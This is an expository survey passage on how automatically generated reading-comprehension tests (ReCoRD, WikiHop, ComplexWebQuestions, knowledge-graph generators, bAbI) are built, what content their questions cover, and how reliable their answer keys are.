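ReCoRD relies on the structure of news articles, in which the opening paragraphs summarise an event and later ones add details and consequences. It uses the opening paragraphs and the article's bullet points as the passage, and a later sentence with one name hidden as the question. That sentence cannot share any three consecutive words with the passage, and every name in it must appear in the passage.

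Suppose the story of Ana and Tom continued: "Berg later apologised for not checking whether anyone was coming back." If "Berg" is hidden, a reader has to work out who had something to apologise for, using the locked door, Ana's absence when Tom arrived, and the knowledge that a locked door keeps people out. (ReCoRD would require a longer passage with more names.) The question draws on implied and background propositions that a summary bullet might not involve, though the answer is still a name.

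The algorithm produced 770,000 such questions. Zhang and colleagues first discarded the 68% that an existing neural network could answer. They then gave the remaining 244,000 to paid workers, who got about half right, and kept only the questions that a worker had answered correctly. For the development and test questions, two workers had to agree with the answer key. The final collection has about 120,000 questions.

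In a hand analysis of 100 questions, 75 required common sense, six required information from several sentences but no common sense, and only three were paraphrases. Ten could be answered from partial clues, and six were ambiguous. One of the 75 concerns a man who stole the keys to a Porsche in a burglary and filmed himself boasting about the car. To work out who was jailed for four years, the reader has to know that car thieves go to prison.

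The passage neither states nor strictly implies that anyone went to prison. Zhang and colleagues define the task as choosing the name that makes the sentence most likely, given the passage and what the reader already knows. ReCoRD therefore tests whether a reader can predict how a story continues. That depends on understanding the story, but isn't the same as knowing what the story conveys.

The filters helped create the 45-point gap between people and the best system in 2018. The machine filter removed questions that a typical network could answer easily, and the human filter removed questions that people got wrong. The human score of 91.7 comes from a third worker who answered questions that two others had already got right. On the generator's unfiltered questions, people would have done worse and systems better. The gap shows that people in 2018 could answer some questions that machines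 could not, but it does not measure how common such questions are in ordinary reading.

### Later uses

ReCoRD became part of SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests that developers used to compare models. The gap between models and people closed within four years. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022) lists five systems above the human score. The best, Turing NLR v5, scored 96.4, and 95.9% of its answers were exactly right, compared with 91.3% for people.

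In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) doubt that such results show superhuman reading. The ReCoRD workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which Declerck and colleagues suggest may have lowered the human score. Zhang and colleagues had also found that many human errors involved two names that fitted the blank equally well unless the reader had specific background knowledge. A system trained on a lot of news may have that knowledge, or may even have seen the article, and ReCoRD has no markers to prevent it from using what it has learned.

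Current models could score at least 96.4, so the test can hardly distinguish between them. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) still uses ReCoRD, but as one of several checks on whether the length of a model's training texts affects its general language ability.

Researchers also used the CNN and Daily Mail articles for automatic summarisation. They joined each article's bullets back together and trained systems to write them, and later versions of the collection restored the real names. The question generator assumed that the bullets convey what matters and that a hidden name can test a reader's grasp of it. Summarisation needs only the first assumption, and a system can now lose marks for leaving out why something happened.

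Researchers now also hide names to train models. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names with markers throughout the text that small language models learn from, including the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Like Hermann and colleagues, they wanted a model to rely on the text in front of it. One such model answered 59.8% of the questions in SQuAD, which people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, while an otherwise identical model trained on real names answered 55.9%. This is some evidence that markers make a model rely more on the passage. Cohen and colleagues kept times and numbers because a reader may need them to understand the text, though the CNN and Daily Mail question generator never asked about them.

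The answer to a CNN question always appears somewhere in the article, so a system can succeed by picking the right marker to copy. *MemTrain* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by joining 150 Wikipedia passages into one long document and hiding every mention of a chosen entity, such as a place or a number. The model must infer the answer from what the document says about the missing entity, using notes it takes as it reads. Adding this exercise to training on the question-answering task raised one model's average score on questions about long documents from 65.1% to 70.3%. Such an exercise can help a model learn to read even if it asks about only a small part of each text, but a test score also has to represent the parts that weren't tested.

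## Multi-hop questions built from a knowledge graph

A reader who can find the right sentence can answer most CNN and Daily Mail questions. Knowledge-graph generators try to prevent this by starting with facts from different documents. Each fact in the graph is a triple of subject, relation and object, written (s, r, o), such as (Mumbai, country, India). Triples connect when they share an entity, so a program can move from the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai to Mumbai, and from Mumbai to India. Many of these generators use Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers, or Freebase, an older one that closed in the mid-2010s.

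Each step of this kind is a hop, and a multi-hop question should require at least two. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) point out that researchers count hops differently. A hop can lead between documents, between sections of a long document, or between triples. Their definition requires only that the answer follow from two or more pieces of information together. For simplicity, they leave out steps that depend on general knowledge. In the passage about Ana and Tom, for example, readers have to know that people lock doors with keys to work out that Tom has the key, and that step would not count as a hop.

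### The WikiHop algorithm

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, describe one method and apply it twice, to Wikipedia articles (WikiHop) and to abstracts of medical research papers (MedHop). WikiHop reuses an earlier collection that paired Wikidata facts with the Wikipedia article about their subject. In 54.4% of that collection's items, the article never states the answer outright, but articles it links to often do. The algorithm uses those links:

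1. It takes a fact (s, r, o) and turns it into the query (s, r, ?), whose correct answer is o. (The paper's formula gives the answer as s, which is a misprint, since the query already contains s.)
2. It drops the fact if the article about s states the answer.
3. It lists every entity that could be an answer of the right type, meaning every entity that is the object of the same relation in some other fact. For "country", this is a list of countries. If the database gives a second true answer to the query, the algorithm takes that one off the list.
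4. It starts at the article about s and follows links to the articles about the entities mentioned there, then follows the links in those. The search is breadth-first, so it visits everything one link away before anything two links away. It uses only the first paragraph of each article, and a chain can have at most three documents.
5. When a paragraph mentions an entity on the list, that entity becomes a candidate answer, and the documents on the way to it become part of the passage.
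6. If the search never reaches o, the algorithm drops the item. Otherwise the reader gets the query, the documents in random order and the candidates.

In Welbl and colleagues' example, the query is (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?). The article about the gardens places them in Mumbai and mentions their sunset views over the Arabian Sea, but doesn't name a country. The article about Mumbai describes it as the most populous city in India. The article about the Arabian Sea lists the countries around it, including Pakistan, Iran, Somalia and India. All four are candidates, so the reader has to choose based on where the gardens are rather than what they overlook. Without the wrong candidates, a system could pick the only country in the passage.

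The question tests very little of what these paragraphs contain. Its answer depends on the gardens being in Mumbai and Mumbai being in India, but not on the gardens having terraces, Mumbai being the capital of Maharashtra or the city having once been called Bombay. A WikiHop passage averages about 14 documents of about 100 words each, so there is one question for roughly 1,400 words.

### What the algorithm takes for granted

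Step 3 works only if the database lists every true fact. If it omits one, a candidate that the answer key treats as wrong may be right. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge this "closed-world assumption" in a footnote. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, show how much an answer key can depend on the size of the graph. They examined PathQuestion, a set of questions made from chains of Freebase triples, which came with a small graph of 3,377 triples and a larger one of 375,444. When they followed the same chains of relations from the same starting points in the larger graph, they found additional answers for 2,158 of the 2,923 groups of related questions. Some of these answers may not fit the question as worded, but the key marks even those that do as wrong. Missing facts affect WikiHop less, because they matter only if the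 missing answer is among the candidates.

The algorithm also uses only the first paragraph of each article. Welbl and colleagues chose first paragraphs because relevant information tends to come early in an article, but the questions therefore can't draw on anything an article mentions only later.

A third assumption is that documents support the answer if a chain of links connects them to it. Taking answers from a database without checking that the text supports them is called distant supervision. Welbl and colleagues tested how often it fails (results below).

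The assumption about what is worth asking is harder to test. A fact gets a question because it is in the graph and finding it takes several documents. For the news questions, an editor had at least decided what mattered in each article. Wikidata's volunteers choose which facts to record about the gardens, but they don't judge what a reader should learn from a particular text. Step 2 then removes every fact that an article states directly about its own subject, although stating such facts is the main purpose of an encyclopedia article. WikiHop can still use one of these facts as a link in a chain about something else, as it does with Mumbai being in India.

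### 277 relation types and one

WikiHop's queries use 277 relation types, but the 25 most common account for 73% of the items. The most common is the kind of thing the subject is (10.7%), followed by the administrative area it belongs to (9.5%), a person's occupation (7.3%), a person's place of birth (5.8%) and a musician's record label (5.3%). Several of the 25 have dates as answers, which is impossible in a test with hidden names, but none covers why something happened or what somebody wanted.

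MedHop has only one relation type, "interacts with", which connects two drugs. Its facts come from DrugBank, a database of medicines, and its queries take the form (Leuprolide, interacts with, ?). In Welbl and colleagues' example, one abstract reports that a protein blocks an effect of Leuprolide, and another reports that the drug Triptorelin strongly activates that protein. Triptorelin is therefore likely to change how well Leuprolide works. No single abstract mentions both drugs, so the connection can be found only by combining abstracts.

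A high score on MedHop would be relevant evidence that a system can find drug interactions that no single paper has reported. It would be little evidence that the system understands medical abstracts, which also report what the researchers did, to whom, at what dose and with what result. WikiHop covers a broader range of subjects, but its questions, like MedHop's, only require the system to identify which entity stands in a given relation to another.

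### How often the text supports the answer

To find out how often distant supervision fails, Welbl and colleagues examined 100 WikiHop items by hand.

| What the documents show | Items |
|---|---|
| One answer, and it follows from several documents | 36 |
| One answer is likely, from several documents | 9 |
| Several candidates are plausible | 15 |
| Two candidates differ only in how specific they are | 11 |
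| One document is enough | 9 |
| The answer does not follow from the documents | 12 |
| Wikidata and Wikipedia disagree | 8 |

Only 45 of the 100 sampled items clearly worked as intended. In 20, the documents either failed to support the answer or contradicted it, so the assumption behind distant supervision was false for them. The true share of such items could easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%. Another 26 items had more than one defensible answer. For example, the options for the administrative area that West Suffolk belongs to include both Suffolk and England, but only one is counted as correct.

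A larger check with paid workers gave similar results. Three workers judged each item, seeing the supposed fact and only the documents leading to it, which made the task much easier than answering the query. Among the items on which a majority agreed, workers judged that the fact followed from the text in 59.8%, was likely in 14.2% and did not follow in 25.9%. Agreement between workers was only fair, so these percentages are approximate. For MedHop, an annotator who also saw only the relevant abstracts judged that the answer followed or was likely in 68% of cases.

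Error rates of this size matter more in a test than in training data, where a system can still learn from the sound items. Welbl and colleagues therefore validated part of the WikiHop test, keeping only items for which at least two of the three workers judged that the answer follows from the text and requires several documents. A person who answered 100 ordinary items got 74% right, and accuracy on 100 validated items was 85%. Validation removes faulty items but does not add questions about the rest of the documents.

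### When the documents give the answer away

The search for documents created a problem of its own. If the article about London is in the passage, the answer is probably the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A system could learn such associations and ignore both the query and the text. To see how far this would get, Welbl and colleagues counted, for each document d and candidate c, how many training items had d in the passage and c as the correct answer. Their "document-cue" program picks the candidate with the highest count:

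answer = the c that maximises max count(d, c) over all documents d in the passage

Before any correction, this program answered 74.6% of the questions correctly without reading a sentence. One pairing, the definition of a U.S. state with the answer "United States of America", appeared in 68,233 training items, 12.9% of the total.

Welbl and colleagues then removed every item containing a document-candidate pair with a count above 20. They also limited each answer to 0.1% of the dataset and left out articles about the United States. The document-cue program's score fell to 36.7%, still about three times the 11.5% from random guessing.

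The correction cut the training items by 92%, from 527,773 to 43,738. Judging by the highest counts, many of the removed questions had answers such as the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy or "taxon" (any named group of living things). As with Who-did-What, the filter changed what the test covers. It removed questions about some of the most common facts in an encyclopedia because too many articles point to them.

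Welbl and colleagues' other remedy, which removes no items, was to replace the candidates with random placeholders, much like the markers in the CNN questions. The document-cue program then scored 7.4%, no better than chance. Their better neural network rose from 42.9% to 54.5%, probably because a single placeholder is easier to pick out than a long name. The placeholders were essential for MedHop, which had too few items to filter. Some drugs interact with far more drugs than others (743 for aspirin, 34 for isotretinoin), so choosing the candidate that had most often been right in training answered 58.4% of MedHop's questions correctly, more than either neural network did. With placeholders, this strategy scored 10.4%.

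### ComplexWebQuestions

WikiHop's queries are triples with one element missing rather than English sentences. *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) builds ComplexWebQuestions from 4,737 simple English questions that already had matching Freebase queries. A program makes each query more complex in one of four ways.

| Change | Share | What the program does | Resulting question |
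|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 45% | Replaces a name with a description of the thing named | "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" |
| Conjunction | 45% | Adds a second condition | Which Robert Pattinson film did Erwin Stoff produce? |
| Superlative | 5% | Keeps only the answer with the highest or lowest value | Which of Ernest Rutherford's schools opened most recently? |
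| Comparative | 5% | Keeps only answers above or below some number | Which countries bordering Mexico have an army smaller than 1,050? |

For the last three, the original question must have more than one answer, and the new condition must rule out some but not all of them. The program uses 687 hand-made templates to turn the new query into clumsy English. Paid workers then rewrite this, with a bonus for changing it a lot. The answers come from Freebase. The finished collection has 34,689 questions, which cost an average of 11 cents each.

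A program determines the content of these questions, and people only reword them. For example, the program added a condition about the number of floors to a question about what to see in Vienna, and a worker rewrote the result as "What building in Vienna, Austria has 50 floors?" Talmor and Berant concede that the distribution of questions is artificial.

ComplexWebQuestions has no fixed passage. A system searches the web for potentially useful documents, so nobody can calculate what share of a passage the questions cover. Dunietz and colleagues note that when the documents come after the questions, the questions test only small portions of them. *Dynamic-KGQA* (Dammu, Naidu and Shah, 2025), a more recent generator, drops the documents and uses a text only to pick a topic. A program finds the entities that the text mentions, gathers the triples around them from the YAGO database and trims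 these to a small connected graph. A language model then writes questions about that graph, with new ones on every run so that systems can't memorise them. The starting text might explain why something happened, but the questions won't cover that explanation unless YAGO records it.

The answers can be unreliable even though they come from a database. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked samples from 16 question sets that use knowledge graphs. They judged 49.3% of 300 ComplexWebQuestions items correct, and 52% of 100 items from the set of simple questions it was built from. One of those simple questions asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and the answer key gives 2005. Another asks who is president of Peru "now", and the listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. For Dynamic-KGQA, they judged 45% of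 60 items correct. One item asks which American actress is known for a film in which she also starred, a description that fits many actresses, but the only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan.

Zhang and colleagues also built a generator in which a language model writes a question and a database query for it. A program runs the query on an up-to-date copy of Wikidata and keeps the question only if the results match the model's answer. They judged 96% of 300 such items correct. Bad answer keys can therefore be fixed, but the restriction to facts in the database is harder to fix because it comes from the method.

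### Graphs that a model extracts from the documents

Several recent generators use a language model to extract triples from the documents, rather than taking them from a ready-made database. A program then looks for chains among the triples. Because the answer comes from the text, there is no need to assume that the documents support a fact taken from elsewhere, but the method relies on the model extracting the facts correctly.

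Some of these generators make training data. Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026), in *OCC-RAG*, train small language models to answer only from the text they are given. For the multi-hop questions, their generator extracts a graph from Wikipedia paragraphs and searches it for five fixed patterns, such as two facts that share an entity. A language model receives the matching facts and the paragraphs and writes the question. Savkin and colleagues give three reasons for using a graph instead of simply asking a model for hard questions:

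- Many passages have plenty of facts but no entity that connects two of them, and the graph shows where such a connection exists.
- A model can write a good question and get its own answer wrong, whereas the chain fixes the answer in advance.
- The designers can decide how many questions of each pattern they want.

The knowledge graph produced a small part of the training data. Of about 3.25 million question-and-answer pairs, 262,000 were multi-hop questions about a single passage and 165,000 were multi-hop questions that required several passages. Another 2.78 million were single-hop questions that a model wrote directly from a paragraph.

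Alibaba trained the language model *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) partly on questions of this kind. The developers extracted triples from long documents, joined them across documents and sampled chains by random or breadth-first search. They spread each chain over several documents and disguised some details, for instance replacing a date with "the year ending with 5 in the late 20th century". Their question types include causal analysis and hypothetical scenarios, which the older generators lacked. After checks, 14,100 of 42,700 questions remained, including some made by two other methods.

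*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia's hyperlinks as the graph instead of extracting triples. Its program starts at one article and takes eight steps, and at each step a language model picks the most relevant of up to five linked articles. The program then prompts a model for a question about some attribute of the last entity. The collection has 2,815 questions, each with about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Training a small model with rewards only for right answers raised its average on five tests from 53.3 to 53.7. Also rewarding it for mentioning the entities along the chain of articles raised the average to 59.0.

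Others use the same approach to make tests. Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGOn*, describe a test that they update regularly from Russian news. It is for systems that first search a collection of articles and then answer. A model extracts triples from the latest articles, and a program discards those that are already in Wikidata, because a system could know them without the news. It then looks for four patterns:

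- *Simple*: one fact, as in "Who voiced Morty Smith?"
- *Set*: several facts with the same relation, as in a question about which projects a composer wrote music for.
- *Multi-hop*: two facts with the shared entity left unnamed, as in "In which country is the company located that sold 2139 cars in 2023?"
- *Conditional*: two facts with the shared entity as the answer, as in a question about who both performed at a certain bar and met a certain television presenter.

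A language model phrases the questions. Several filters then remove unsuitable ones, such as those without named entities, leaving 150 questions of each kind. One filter is a model that judges whether the article contains the answer. Human raters agreed with 94% of its approvals, which suggests fewer unsupported answers than in WikiHop, though WikiHop was checked with a different method. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) describes another such test, with about 1,000 questions for each of several fields. This test links each question to a path in a graph and to supporting text.

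| Generator | Source of facts | How it picks a chain | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHop, MedHop | Ready-made database | Search through linked documents | Training and tests |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Ready-made database | Four ways to extend a query | Training and tests |
| Dynamic-KGQA | Ready-made database | A language model's choice within a small graph | Mainly tests |
| OCC-RAG | Triples extracted from paragraphs | Five fixed patterns | Training |
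| QwenLong-L1.5 | Triples extracted from long documents | Random or breadth-first search | Training |
| LongTraceRL | Linked Wikipedia articles | Eight steps, each chosen by a language model | Training |
| DRAGOn | Triples extracted from news | Four fixed patterns | Tests |

### How much of a text survives extraction

Questions built from a knowledge graph can cover only the facts the graph contains. *KGGen* (2025) introduced MINE, a test that measures how many of a text's facts a graph includes. A language model lists 15 facts from each of 100 articles, and another program builds a graph from each article. For each fact, the test collects the parts of the graph closest to it in meaning, along with everything within two steps of them, and a model judges whether this collection contains the fact.

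Results vary a lot with the extraction program. *Wikontic* (2025) reports that the program it describes, which Savkin and colleagues use, keeps 84% to 86% of the facts, while GraphRAG, a widely used alternative, keeps 48%. *AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86% to 88% for a newer program. Even good programs therefore lose about one stated fact in eight. The figures also don't measure coverage of unstated content, because MINE's facts are all statements from the article. They are close to a measure of coverage in which the list C contains only the facts a model selected.

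What the graph keeps also depends on its format. A triple holds only two things and a relation between them, so Chepurova and colleagues add optional notes to each triple for details such as time, place and condition. An extraction prompt printed in *SocraticKG* (2026) requires the subject and object to be short noun phrases. If a phrase contains a verb, the model must rewrite it as a noun or skip the triple. Causes may be lost this way, because a sentence that explains one event by another contains at least two verbs. *Structure-Augmented Reasoning Generation* (2025), in contrast, uses a prompt that specifically requests links of cause, place and time, including triples of the form "event A led to event B".

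### What a graph of Ana and Tom would hold

A ready-made database would contain none of the 20 propositions about Ana and Tom, unless one of the two people were famous. The nearest fact in Wikidata is that Lisbon is in Portugal, which the passage doesn't mention. If the office had its own Wikipedia article, WikiHop could include a question about which country the office is in. To answer it, the reader would need proposition 2, that the office is in Lisbon, and a second document about the city.

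Extraction does much better. A model that follows the noun-phrase rule could produce triples such as (office, located in, Lisbon), (office, had, heating failure), (Tom Berg, colleague of, Ana Reis) and (Tom Berg, locked, door).

| Propositions | Plain triples | Triples with times and causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10: the office's location and state, the contract, the two colleagues, the locked door | Yes | Yes |
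| 1, 8, 11: when Ana left, when Tom came, when she asked for the key | The events, without their times | Yes |
| 4: Ana left because the heating had failed | Probably not | Yes |
| 13: Tom has the key | Only if the model infers it | Only if the model infers it |
| 12, 14, 15, 16: the other implied propositions | No | No |
| 17 to 20: general knowledge | No | No |

Plain triples hold seven of the 20 propositions, or 35%. Adding times and causes covers all 11 that the text states, or 55%, which is the same ceiling as for deleting every fifth word. If the model also infers that Tom has the key, coverage rises to 60%. These estimates assume careful extraction, and an actual program would probably miss some propositions.

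Leaving out the times does more damage than the count suggests. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), which builds graphs from novels, notes that relations in a story change over time, so a fixed set of triples loses information from the text. Ana is in the office until noon and in a café afterwards. A graph without times would place her in both locations and could not show that she was out when Tom arrived. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* attaches two times to each triple, the chapter and the moment within the story.

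Most facts in the graph will never become a multi-hop question, because the generator needs a chain of linked facts. From the triples above, it could produce "What did Ana Reis's colleague lock?", which combines propositions 7 and 10. If the graph also records that Tom found the office empty, it could produce "In which city did Ana's colleague find an empty office?", which combines 2, 7 and 9. Both questions are answerable, but probably no one would want to know the answers. "Where did Ana take the contract?" takes only one hop, so a multi-hop generator won't produce it. "Who can let Ana back in?" takes several steps, but some of them depend on knowing what keys do, and the graph has no triple for that.

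### Whether extraction makes the choice more principled

Dunietz and colleagues objected in 2020 that the graphs behind WikiHop and ComplexWebQuestions hold only a fraction of their documents' content, selected on no principle. Extracting the graph from the documents themselves removes much of the first problem, because designers can measure what the graph leaves out and can choose to extract causes and times.

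The second problem remains, because the generator still picks facts by the shape of the chain. Savkin and colleagues select facts by pattern, and Lin and colleagues look for eight links in a row. QwenLong-L1.5 selects by random or breadth-first search and by how widely the facts are scattered. Chernogorskii and colleagues come closest to selecting by content, since they keep only facts that are new to Wikidata. But they do this mainly to stop systems from answering from memory, and a sales figure can pass this filter as easily as an article's main event. A designer could rank the extracted facts by importance before looking for chains, but none of these generators does so.

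*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) generates questions without a knowledge graph, which avoids the work of building one. The generator retrieves similar passages from a collection, then prompts a language model to name a topic they share and to write a question that combines them. Human raters found 92% of the answers correct in one sample of 100 questions and 98% in another. The questions can cover anything the passages state or imply, including causes and times, and the language model selects what to ask about.

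## Questions about a simulated world

In a simulated-world test, a program keeps a record of a small world and generates both the text and the answers from it. This avoids the loss that can occur when a program extracts a graph from a finished text and misses some of what the text states. The best-known generator of this kind produced the 20 bAbI tasks, which Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*.

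### From a command to a question

The bAbI simulator works like an old text adventure game. Its world contains places, objects and characters, and the program stores the state of each one: where it is, what it holds, its size and colour, and, for characters, conditions such as hunger. It produces an item in five steps:

1. It picks a character and a command, such as "go", "get", "give" or "drop". The choice is random unless a rule applies, for example that a hungry character looks for food. Each task allows only the commands it needs.
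2. It checks the command against a few constraints. Nobody can pick up an object that someone already has, drop something they aren't holding, or go to a place that isn't connected to where they are.
3. It updates the stored states and adds the command to a log.
4. A small grammar turns each command in the log into a sentence. "Get" becomes "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and "he" can replace a name.
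5. It fills in a question form and works out the answer from the stored states. For the training questions, it also lists the sentences on which the answer depends.

Weston and colleagues give a log of three commands for a question that takes two facts to answer. The grammar typically produces sentences like those on the right.

| Command | What the program stores | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| joe go playground | Joe is in the playground | Joe went to the playground. |
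| bob go office | Bob is in the office | Bob travelled to the office. |
| joe get football | Joe has the football | Joe picked up the football. |

The form "Where is the …?" gives "Where is the football?" The program finds that Joe has the football and is in the playground, so the answer is "playground". A reader has to combine the first and third sentences and ignore the second. If the next command is "joe go kitchen", the answer changes to "kitchen", although the new sentence doesn't mention the football.

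The 20 tasks use a vocabulary of about 150 words, and a typical world has four characters, six places and three objects. Every answer is a single word or a short list. In *Reasoning in Vector Space*, Lee, He and colleagues (2015) write that the questions need fairly complex reasoning but "only minimal semantic understanding". They found that a single relation, in which one thing belongs to another, is enough for the tasks with one, two and three supporting facts. For example, if the football belongs to Joe and Joe belongs to the playground, the football is in the playground.

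### What bAbI could ask and what it asks

Calculating coverage requires a list of the content, which the program already has. In a world with four characters and three objects, seven "Where is …?" questions cover where everything is, and three "Who has …?" questions cover who is carrying what. Asking all ten after each sentence of a six-sentence story takes 60 questions, minus those the text doesn't yet answer. If the story is only about moving and carrying things, these questions cover everything it states.

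Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) did something similar in *Dyna-bAbI*. They rebuilt the simulator and added every possible question about where a person or object was to the training stories of 12 tasks, which raised the number of questions from 108,000 to 368,831.

The published tasks cover much less because Weston and colleagues modelled bAbI on software testing, where each test checks one function in the simplest possible way so that a failure shows what needs fixing. They therefore organised most of the tasks by form of reasoning or feature of language.

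| What the tasks vary | Tasks | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts to combine | 1 to 3 | Where was the apple before the kitchen? |
| Who did what to whom | 4, 5 | Who gave the cake to Fred? |
| Form of the answer (yes or no, a number, a list) | 6 to 8 | How many objects is Daniel holding? |
| Negation, uncertainty, pronouns, joint subjects | 9 to 13 | Is John in the classroom? (maybe) |
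| Deduction and induction | 15, 16 | What is Gertrude afraid of? |
| Time, position, size, routes, motives | 14, 17 to 20 | Why did John go to the kitchen? |

This leaves gaps even in very simple stories. When Mary gives Fred a cake, the two must be in the same place. Tamari and colleagues note that two of their 12 tasks have stories about giving, but neither includes questions about where the people are. Systems trained on the original questions had trouble with this inference.

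The tasks in the last row come closer to testing content, and they overlap with the dimensions along which, according to Zwaan, readers connect events. In task 14, the story gives Julie's location yesterday, this afternoon and this evening, and the question is where she was before the park. The question in task 17 is whether one coloured shape is to the right of another, and in task 18 whether a box will fit in a suitcase. In task 19, the kitchen is north of the hallway and the den is east of the hallway, so the route from the den to the kitchen is "west, north". But each task has its own very short stories, and no story has questions about time, space and motives together.

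Task 20, on motives, is the simplest of them. If a story says that John is hungry and goes to the kitchen, the answer to why he went there is "hungry". *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) needed only one short rule to answer such questions, which finds the state that the story gives for the character and checks that it goes with that place. Weston and colleagues used a classifier based only on short sequences of words for comparison, and it scored 76% on this task, its best result on any of the 20. "Why" questions are rare among generated tests, but these hardly require a reader to work out a motive.

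### Ana and Tom as a world state

Most of the passage about Ana and Tom can be written in bAbI's command language, for example as "set heating broken; ana get contract; ana go café; tom go office; tom look; set door locked". The last sentence cannot be, because bAbI has no command for asking somebody for something.

The table starts with what bAbI's commands and states can represent, then adds features one at a time. This starting point overstates what bAbI tests, because bAbI can store that a door is locked but none of its 20 tasks includes a question about locked doors.

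| What the world needs | Propositions this adds | Sample question | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI's own commands and states | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14 | Was the contract in the office when Tom arrived? | 40% |
| A clock | 1, 8, 15 | When did Ana leave? | 55% |
| Places within places, ties between people, a command for asking | 2, 7, 11 | What did Ana ask Tom for? | 70% |
| Rules linking causes and goals to actions | 4, 16 | Why did Ana leave? | 80% |
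| Questions about the rules themselves | 17 to 20 | What happens to an office without heating? | 100% |

The program behind a simulated world updates everyone's location after each command and moves whatever they carry. The simulation therefore automatically shows that Ana and the contract were gone when Tom arrived, which a graph of plain triples does not. The program's rules already include Proposition 19, that a thing someone has carried away is no longer where it was.

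Coverage can in principle reach 100%, but only if the designer foresees every kind of fact. For example, the program can ask why Ana left only if someone has written a rule that people leave cold offices. In *What's my model inside of?*, Tamari (2023) argues similarly that, across language research, the environments in which researchers train and test models limit what those models can do with language.

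A complete record can also include facts that the text has not yet revealed. If the program stores from the start that Tom has the key, it could generate a question about who has the key when the reader has seen only the first sentence and could not know. The designer therefore also needs to record what the text has revealed so far.

The biggest restriction is that the program can ask only about worlds that somebody has encoded. Stories it writes itself need no extra encoding, but they contain little to understand. For a real news article or novel, a person would have to write the log by hand or a language model would have to extract it, and the model could lose facts, as it can when extracting a graph.

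### Is passing bAbI a prerequisite for understanding?

Weston and colleagues call the tasks a prerequisite for full language understanding. They argue that a system that fails any of the tasks will probably also fail real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, but they don't claim that a system that passes is close to understanding. They set the pass mark at 95%, which they describe as arbitrary. Their best network averaged 93% but scored only 65% on questions about position and 36% on those about routes, even though its training data marked the sentences that mattered for each question.

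If the claim is right, good readers should not fail. They will rarely lose marks because of a faulty answer key, as the key is far more reliable than WikiHop's. Yang and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to turn each sentence into a logical fact, and a program with hand-written rules to work out the answers. This combination averaged 99.99% and disagreed with the key on only two questions, both of which had more than one defensible answer.

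Some tasks nevertheless require an answer that a careful reader might refuse to give. In the sample item for task 16, Lily is a swan, Lily is white and Greg is a swan, and the correct answer to "What color is Greg?" is "white". One white swan is weak evidence that another is white, so someone could understand the text fully and still answer that it doesn't give Greg's color.

GPT-3 on its own did badly. With a few solved examples in the prompt, it averaged 80.3% and passed six of the 20 tasks. When the examples also spelled out the reasoning, it averaged 86.2% and passed ten. It scored 21% and 29% on routes. STM, a network trained only on bAbI, averaged 99.85%. But GPT-3 could handle a far wider range of English than STM, which had a vocabulary of about 150 words, so the bAbI scores did not rank the two by how well they read. These are the latest bAbI results found. They date from 2023 and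 concern a model that has long since been replaced, so they don't show how current models would do.

GPT-3's low score on routes probably reflected a real weakness, but not necessarily in reading. A reader can understand that the den is east of the hallway and still fail to find a route through five rooms. Weston and colleagues themselves thought the tasks on routes and position required a general search procedure. Long stories can cause similar problems. Tamari and colleagues report that the stories for task 3 average 52 sentences, so the task also tests memory. The prerequisite claim is most convincing for the simplest tasks, since a system that can't say where Joe is after "Joe went to the playground" can't follow a story.

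A system can also pass without reading well. Lee and colleagues designed a vector encoding for the sentences and inference steps for each type of question, and reached near-perfect scores on all 20 tasks. Weston and colleagues had warned against such hand-made solutions because they wanted to know whether a system could learn to solve the tasks. They also released a version with scrambled English words that people can't read, and expected a good learning system to do about as well on it as on the original. If scrambling the words makes little difference, the test measures how well a system learns patterns in symbols, which is only part of reading English.

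Tamari and colleagues took systems that had learned several tasks in training and tested them on questions that combined elements of those tasks in new ways. For example, a system might learn from separate stories that objects move with the people who carry them and that "he" refers to the last man mentioned, then get a question that requires both.

| System | Seven original tasks | New mixture of the seven |
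|---|---|---|
| EntNet (designed for tasks like bAbI) | 96.8% | 22.2% |
| STM (designed for tasks like bAbI) | 99.4% | 26.7% |
| BiDAF (general question answering) | 99.98% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa (pre-trained on large amounts of text) | 99.98% | 57.7% |
| T5 (pre-trained on large amounts of text) | 99.8% | 62.7% |

Scores dropped partly because many of the new questions were harder, requiring more facts. But the systems had seen every element of these questions before, and a person who understood the original stories would hardly find the new combinations a different kind of task. Near-perfect scores on the original tasks were therefore poor evidence of understanding, even within bAbI's tiny world.

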